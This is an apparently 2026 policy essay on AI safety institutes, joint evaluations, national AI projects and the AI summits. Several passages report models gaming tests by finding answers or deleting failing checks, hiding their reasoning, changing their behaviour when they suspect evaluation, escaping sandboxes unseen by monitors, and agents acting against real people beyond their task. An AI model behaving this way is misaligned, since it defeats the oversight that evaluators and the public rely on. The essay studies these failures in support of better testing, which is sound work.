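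The United States went further when it renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre became the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its testing agreements are also meant to give officials a clear view of international competition in AI, so it now has to help track the race as well as find dangerous faults.

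The name change from CAISI to CAISSI probably matters less, since it follows the president's order on terminology. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of Mythos, the Anthropic model that only selected organizations could use.

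Before an evaluation starts, the company and the institute agree on which version of the model the testers will use, for how long, and how they will protect what they learn. Testers usually send requests to the model over a secure connection, and the company keeps the weights.

The institute then chooses what to test. Cyber security tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, and biology tests check whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make the model answer requests it should refuse. Autonomy tests check whether the model can do AI research or copy itself without help.

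The published Mythos results were about hacking. The first tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. A year earlier, no model could solve any at that level.

The second test was closer to a real attack. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

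The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. But such tests can also understate the danger, because a model that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. The institute warned of this in July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

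The developer and the government see more than the public does, since some details would help attackers. Ministers used the Mythos findings almost at once. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models could now do hacking work that once required rare skills. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* notes that the letter cited the institute's tests of Mythos. As Quinn reported, the ministers also passed on the institute's estimate that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months, a rate that would make them grow eightfold in a year.

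The developer then decides whether to repair a weakness, add safeguards, delay the release or do nothing. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos, but the institute could not have forced it to.

Restricting a model may not give defenders long to prepare, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but attackers can also download them.

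The institute also advises its own government directly. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), a Danish newspaper article, called the letter ominous and reported that a new advance had sped up AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control.

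### The Network

The institutes founded their Network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They meet, compare methods and run joint tests, but the Network cannot inspect a lab or give its members orders.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the Trump administration, which dislikes the language of AI safety, to remain a member.

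Members met again in Seoul in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes essays on unsettled questions that three of them published around that meeting. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product rather than only the model inside it. Canada's argued that evaluators should share their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking what decision their result could change.

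### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean researchers tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. None of these abilities is dangerous; the aim was to see how differences in method affected the results. The teams therefore recorded every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. They also used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Such details can affect the results. For example, a model that reasons at length may get a sum wrong only because one team's software cuts its answer short.

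The second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated requests in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore be less safe in other languages.

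The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber security. According to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the aim was to build better shared tests. The members were more interested in problems with their methods than in the agents' scores, so the exercise provides little evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

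The United States helped run the first test, but it is the only member missing from the published participant lists for the second and third. The government with the best access to frontier labs therefore seems to have played little part in the Network's largest exercises.

### The guidance completed in 2026

The Network finished its first best-practice document in time for the Seoul meeting. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who use existing tests and have software grade the answers. It builds on guidance NIST had already drafted.

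Much of its advice is about finding out what a model can really do. A badly worded question may make a capable model look weak, so evaluators should try different instructions and settings. But if they keep adjusting these until the model does well on particular questions, the score will be misleadingly high. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into groups. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, about 150 to improve the instructions, and the remaining 46 only once, for the final score.

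A model may also cheat by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left on the computer or deleting a check that it is failing. Evaluators should cut off internet access where they can, keep complete records and read some of them. Models may also have seen public questions during training, which is one reason to keep some test material private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models with its own data.

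A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Evaluators can report any output that mentions being tested, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The guidance offers no reliable way to measure this.

It also leaves out much of what matters most for loss of control. It does not cover testing safeguards, judging how a model is inclined to behave, measuring how much the model helps a person do something dangerous, or interpreting results. It mostly leaves agents to other guides. Two institutes that followed it could compare how well models answer questions about viruses, but would have no common way to tell whether an agent would resist being switched off. The members plan to work on agents next.

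### China's counterpart bodies

China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers and institutions launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organizations rather than a single government laboratory. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association mainly represents China in discussions abroad, and its members do the testing.

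Some of that testing resembles the British institute's. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. An accompanying study tested models for dangers including deception, self-copying, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It concluded that none had crossed the framework's red lines, though some needed stronger safeguards.

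These research bodies are separate from China's regulators, which can refuse to register a model. The main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to test public chatbots before launch, whereas Britain and the United States cannot compel companies to undergo tests. The Chinese tests have focused on illegal and politically forbidden content more than on loss of control.

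No Chinese body appears among the participants in the Network's joint tests, even though the second test included Mandarin. Contact with China happens through conferences and national ties instead. In April 2025, Chinese researchers and members of several foreign institutes attended a conference in Singapore that produced shared priorities for safety research. The British institute also helps the UK stay in touch with China, according to Taylor.

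Chinese evaluators can already use the Network's guidance and the Inspect software, because both are public. Sharing the confidential tests would be much harder, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain information that governments want to keep from a rival.

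## Can safety institutes slow a race that their own governments are running?

Safety institutes could slow such a race a little, by showing governments that builders might lose control of an AI developed in a hurry and by giving rivals common tests to negotiate over. They can't stop a government that has decided to race, because it employs them and can classify or ignore what they find. Nationalization would make this problem worse. The tests are also becoming less reliable as models learn to recognize when they are being tested.

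### Warnings that both sides believe

Whether a government races depends partly on how confident it is that it can control what it builds. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States races because it thinks racing carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk. If shared test results raised its estimate of the risk from racing to 30%, holding back would look better.

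Safety institutes' results could slow the race only if both governments believed them and they concerned loss of control. Evidence that a model is very good at hacking may instead speed up the race, because it makes AI look like a weapon worth having. Within two months of the British institute's report on Mythos, the NSA was reportedly using the model against Chinese systems.

Some evidence suggests that alarming behaviour by models can slow developers down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But these companies were reacting to real incidents, and a government that feared a foreign rival might be much harder to persuade.

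Institutes could also agree on thresholds, such as requiring a developer to stop and add safeguards if a model's skill at copying itself exceeds a set level. Testers in different countries would have to get the same result from the same model, and their governments would have to promise in advance to act on it. British and Chinese researchers already test for some of the same dangers, but the Network is still working out common methods for testing agents, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to stop at any particular score.

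Personal trust might help where official statements fail, since a scientist may believe a warning from a colleague that she would dismiss from a diplomat. In 2026 the AI Security Institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and issued a joint statement with Germany on managing AI's risks, but these governments were already friendly. Trust would matter more between American and Chinese testers, who would need permission to talk, enough time in their jobs to get to know each other, and leaders who listened to them.

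Early warning of accidents is more promising. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an accident in one of its own hacking tests. It had given AI agents internet access, and in a few runs they took action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its testing by October.

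Other testers can learn from such a report before they make the same mistake. Early warning would work between rivals only if their governments were equally open about accidents in secret projects. That is a lot to ask, because admitting that a system had briefly escaped control would also reveal that it was capable of escaping.

### Giving safety methods to a rival

An institute could also give a rival better ways to control its AI. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can show when this would help, with one addition. Suppose a new method reduces the speed that a team gives up for safety, so that its score is c − ks instead of c − s, where k is below 1. If both teams have the method, the leader's safety becomes

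s = min(1, Δ/(ke)).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. A method that halves what a developer gives up for a given level of safety (k = 0.5) raises safety to 0.8, as much as doubling the lead would.

If the leader kept the method to itself, its safety would rise further, to 1, because less demanding precautions would also make it harder to catch. But if only the follower had the method, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.27. With two countries equally likely to be ahead, the leader's safety would therefore average about 0.63 if one of them kept the method secret and 0.8 if they shared it. Sharing is better when nobody is sure who is ahead, which is probably the usual situation between secret projects.

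This assumes that the method makes AI safer without making it more capable, and the two are hard to separate. Researchers interested in safety helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risk that cooperating on safety will also advance capabilities, along with the risks of leaking sensitive information and giving a rival opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols are especially suitable for cooperation. Confidential tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons are much less suitable.

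### Sharing the danger without the score

Sharing knowledge about safety affects a race differently from sharing knowledge about who is ahead. If a British tester tells a Chinese tester that a method of monitoring agents fails on advanced models, both countries can look for a better method. But if the British tester says that a particular American model can now do a month of research without help, Chinese officials learn how far behind they are. In the race model, teams that can see a close rival tend to cut corners.

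Institutes could therefore share test methods, safeguards and descriptions of failures, while withholding the scores of unreleased models. AISI did something like this in December 2026, when it published results for a model under the code name DERWENT without saying who had made it. Readers could see that the problem was not limited to one named company's model, though there are so few frontier developers that they might guess who made DERWENT. A code name would hide very little if each country had only one national project.

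A government that is holding back may want its rival to know, but showing this is the role of verification under an agreement. An institute that also tracks foreign competitors, as the American one does, will struggle to convince Chinese testers that its questions are only about safety.

### When the tester and the developer share a boss

Safety institutes currently test companies' products. If an institute finds a serious fault, the company may be embarrassed, but the government usually isn't. In a national project, the government would be responsible for the fault. The president or party leader who had promised to win the race would also oversee the people saying that the leading model was unsafe.

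Without falsifying anything, officials could classify a report, send it only to the project's managers, or ask for another round of tests. The American centre has already stopped publishing the results of its tests on private companies' models, so it would be unlikely to be more open about the government's own.

Foreign partners could also lose access, as Britain briefly did in September 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal to submit a model early that month raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld models. Kelly relayed reports that the White House had asked them to let American authorities test the models first. A US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier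 model.

By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Britain is one of America's closest allies and has the best-funded institute in the Network, yet it lost access because of a request from one White House office. A national project would have no company that might want a foreign opinion, and a refusal might be permanent.

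Nationalization would help testers in some ways. A government could order its own project to admit them at every stage, and testers with security clearances could see training data and failed experiments that a company might hide. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could apply one set of rules for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. It would still have foreign competitors.

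### Safeguards inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what internal oversight of an American project would need. She says there are four priorities but gives only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Seven safety features would support these aims.

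| Feature | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting | Staff report to leaders at regular intervals, after set increases in compute and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run |
| Board | Civilian experts with legal powers from Congress approve or refuse major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for weaknesses in the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
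| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office follows rivals' progress and prepares for emergencies |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check international limits |
| Automated research | The board limits how far AI may speed up or direct the project's own research |

Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. She asks the colleague on duty to stop the run, and he does so at once. (The project keeps him away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.) Within an hour, she sends her reasons to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official hear about it a few hours later.

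The run could restart only after the technical team presented a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) and a supermajority of the board accepted it. The board would also have to approve a model before training, after the main part of training, before staff used it, and whenever they gave it new powers.

An engineer who disagreed with her managers could object through a dissent channel, using a representative who kept her name secret. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

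The intelligence office affects the race most directly. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate it from the teams building AGI, because those teams could exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. If the project paused because of a grave danger, she would have the United States tell China about the danger, preferably with evidence that China could check, and start negotiating a treaty. Sharing the warning might slow both sides.

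The board is probably the weakest part of the plan. Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, so she would make the AGI board's decisions binding. But presidents may now have more power over such boards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode federal agencies' independence. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A president who could dismiss the AGI board's members could eventually get the decisions he wanted from it.

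Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to wait for scientific breakthroughs. She accepts that delay, but a president who believed China was three months behind might refuse to wait.

### What the tests miss

Even an independent institute has limited influence. Most institutes depend on voluntary access and cannot stop a release, and companies may not act on their findings. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other outside evaluators. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of a larger group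 of 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have fixed some of the faults without announcing it, so the true figure is probably higher than 14%. But only fixes that a rival government knows about can reassure it.

The tests may also fail to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, Britain's AISI warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, a result that the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarizes along with others from the report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

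A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures, which come from studying model internals. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the older Opus 5. Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, by an unknown amount.

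Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is planning, and this is getting harder too. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also plan something harmful without leaving a trace.

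In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, and the figures exclude the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

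More access would not necessarily solve these problems. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised outsiders access. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, yet after a security incident involving Mythos 5, it admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that kind of behaviour. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on existing tests.

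To persuade a confident government to slow down, a safety institute needs strong evidence that the government could lose control of its AI. At the moment, the institute is more likely to have evidence that a model is powerful, and only a suspicion that the model's good behaviour might not last.

### What defenders say

Defenders of the institutes can point to practical results. According to the UK government, companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The government calls this roughly a 40-fold improvement, although AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested.

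They can also reply that AISI itself discovered many of the weaknesses in monitoring, and that governments would be worse off not knowing about them. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

These are good reasons to keep the institutes, but weaker reasons to expect the institutes to slow a race. Better safeguards against criminals do little to reassure a foreign government, and might even make leaders more comfortable going faster.

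### Making the testers more independent

Congress could make the American institute legally independent, with a fixed budget, a director whom the president could not easily dismiss, and the right to test models and publish results. It did something similar for nuclear power in 1974, when it moved regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted the industry, to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the courts no longer protect independent agencies from the president, Congress could put the institute under its own control, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Such an institute could inform Congress about a secret project but probably could not stop it.

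Independent evaluators outside the government are another option. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them from voluntary company fees. This would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, which they could do under the White House Accord. The clearinghouse would work best while AGI development remained private, because in a national project the federal government would run both the clearinghouse and the developer.

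Some evaluators are already starting to work inside the labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm while the company is using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to disprove them and publish the results. That would partly answer Brookings' objection, since evaluators would know what their access was supposed to establish.

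AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators should control what they publish and that their pay should never depend on what they find. Current practice lags behind these principles. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

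Foreign observers would do the most to reduce a rival's suspicion, because a Chinese official has little reason to trust even an independent American auditor. They would also be the hardest to admit. The United States could admit allied observers first, under a treaty right of access that no single office in Washington could withdraw. Chinese observers might begin by watching agreed tests of an old model, and later receive test results for newer models without access to the weights.

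Observers from a rival government would have the same doubts about test results as the host's own experts, and their visits would reveal something about who was ahead. Neither government is likely to invite its rival's experts into a secret project until its own leaders have decided they want to slow down.

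## What have the AI summits achieved?

The AI summits have given governments some common language about dangerous AI and prompted several companies to publish safety policies, but they have not limited what any state may build. Safety was the main subject of the first two summits, while the next two focused more on investment and adoption. By 2026 the United States and China were each gathering partners at their own meetings.

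### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, agreed to a declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them.

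Participants in the first summit made very few promises that anyone could check. They agreed to support a network of safety research and hoped to meet again in 2024. Both happened that year, with a second summit in May and the founding of the Network of AI Safety Institutes in November.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement by ministers. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

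The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. They named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. One was helping terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

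Sixteen companies made a separate set of promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to say what level of risk it would find "intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. Four more companies signed later. Three of the 20 are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI never signed.

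### Paris and New Delhi

France and India led the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 governments signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed this time, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, while the United States and Britain refused.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry just as it was taking off. The British government, by contrast, thought the summit's statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. France used the event to attract money, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Current AI, a new partnership for AI in the public interest, was the summit's most checkable promise. It started with $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion within five years.

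The fourth summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, with delegates from more than 100 countries. Dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration was easy to endorse because, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) by the AI policy think tank IAPS, it never mentioned frontier AI and took much of its language from old UN resolutions. Companies promised to share anonymized information about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages. India also announced more than $250 billion of infrastructure pledges, which anyone can later compare with the data centres that companies build.

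The governments at the New Delhi summit had different reasons for preferring these subjects. India, the first host from the developing world, wanted the summit to focus on practical benefits and on helping countries build their own AI. Macron praised India and Europe for choosing technological independence. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, argued that bureaucracy and central control would slow the spread of AI, and that countries could keep control of their own affairs while using American technology. China's delegation described AI as a public good that should help poorer countries.

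These are reasonable goals, because a government without a frontier lab can do little about loss of control but a lot about AI in its hospitals and schools. The timing is odd, though, because the diplomats left frontier AI out of their declaration at the same summit where Sam Altman said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. He also suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA, but the United States had rejected global governance of AI outright.

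Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

The summits are getting further apart. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, but 16 months will pass between New Delhi and Geneva. At the rate the British institute estimated in 2026, AI's cyber abilities would grow sixteenfold over those 16 months.

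### Which companies kept their promises

The companies had until the Paris summit to meet their commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a tracker run by campaigners, who judged that six companies had fully met their commitments by then, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

More companies published frameworks later. In December 2025 the research organization METR counted 12, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and recorded what was in them:

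| Company | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

The Seoul promise covered all three, so only six of the 20 companies had put all of it in writing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

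All three Chinese signatories are among the six, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. An American official who wanted to know at what point Zhipu would stop developing a model would have no framework to consult. But Western companies broke the promise too, so the missing frameworks are poor evidence that Chinese companies are especially careless.

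A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable.

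Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, although they had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research. Several companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors'. If every company did that, they could all become more reckless without breaking their own rules.

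The Seoul summit prompted at most nine of these documents, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when it met. Its larger effect may have been on legislators, who could now make an existing practice compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and companies can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework.

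These laws apply to companies. If a government took over a lab, it would inherit a framework it had never signed, and a California law could hardly stop a federal project.

### What happened to the governments' thresholds

Governments did worse than the companies. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before Paris, but the Paris statement contained none, and the New Delhi Declaration left out the models the thresholds were meant for. Each company still decides what risk is intolerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, observed that even companies' thresholds are often implicit. Outsiders can infer them only from what a company does, such as restricting access to a model or delaying its release.

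Without common thresholds, a government that paused could not say what it was waiting for its rival to do.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product may be a scientific assessment. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and a group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio writes it. The group finished an interim version for the Seoul summit and a full one for Paris, and it published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in the month of the New Delhi summit. The experts gather evidence and leave policy to governments.

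The report's main achievement has probably been to give officials a shared set of categories for the dangers of AI. These are misuse, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market. Brookings, an American think tank, held a discussion of the year's meetings in July 2026, summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Participants noted that the three categories now appear in Chinese AI law and affect which risks Chinese officials track. They also said that California had drawn on the report for its rules on reporting AI accidents.

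That is more than most scientific reports achieve, although the only evidence for it is what people said at one meeting. The report has had less effect on the summits. The diplomats in New Delhi had a new edition available and still did not mention frontier AI.

### The rival meetings of 2026

Governments now have several other places to discuss AI. The United Nations launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. The UN's scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. Some participants in the Brookings discussion considered the Dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract.

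Consultations for the Dialogue exposed a disagreement about its purpose. Governments' top priority was getting help to build their own AI, whereas nearly every other group put safety first. The Dialogue may be short-lived, because the General Assembly has authorized only one more meeting. The scientific panel has a three-year term.

China held its own gathering in Shanghai that month. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, although the organization is outside the UN.

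President Xi Jinping spoke of a fairer system of global governance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) interprets the organization's launch as a sign that China is increasingly comfortable promoting its own aims to developing countries. Brookings' participants, however, pointed out that no Western country had joined, and thought the organization was more for show than for making commitments. In their view, China had done more for other countries by giving away AI models than through diplomacy.

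The United States had held its Pax Silica summit in Washington three weeks earlier. Ten new partners joined, and 34 countries signed a joint statement with the United States in favour of AI growth. The group's first practical project is a pilot scheme to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Many members mainly wanted to know whether they could still rely on American models after the restrictions on Fable 5. Several of Brookings' participants wondered what the group had to offer.

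The United States does not want a global regulator, and offers other countries a place in its supply chain and access to its products, while China offers membership of a new international organization and help with developing AI at home. Both are competing for partners, and neither has made loss of control over AI the main subject of its agenda. Some countries see no need to choose between the two. Kazakhstan, for example, joined both groups within a month.

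The two governments can still agree to joint statements. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20 countries, including China, issued one on emerging technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The statement covered innovation and worker training, which threaten neither country's plans.

### What a summit can do about a race

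Summits can set deadlines, which have worked to some extent. Companies that might have put off writing a framework indefinitely had to finish one by February 2025 or explain why they hadn't, and scientists finished their reports in time for ministers to read them. Summits can also give officials a common vocabulary. If American and Chinese officials already mean the same thing by "loss of control", they can start negotiating about it sooner.

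A summit can also bring leaders together, but this has mattered less than it might have. More than 20 heads of state and government attended the New Delhi summit, while the United States sent the president's science adviser and China sent a vice minister. Presidents Trump and Xi deal with each other in their own meetings.

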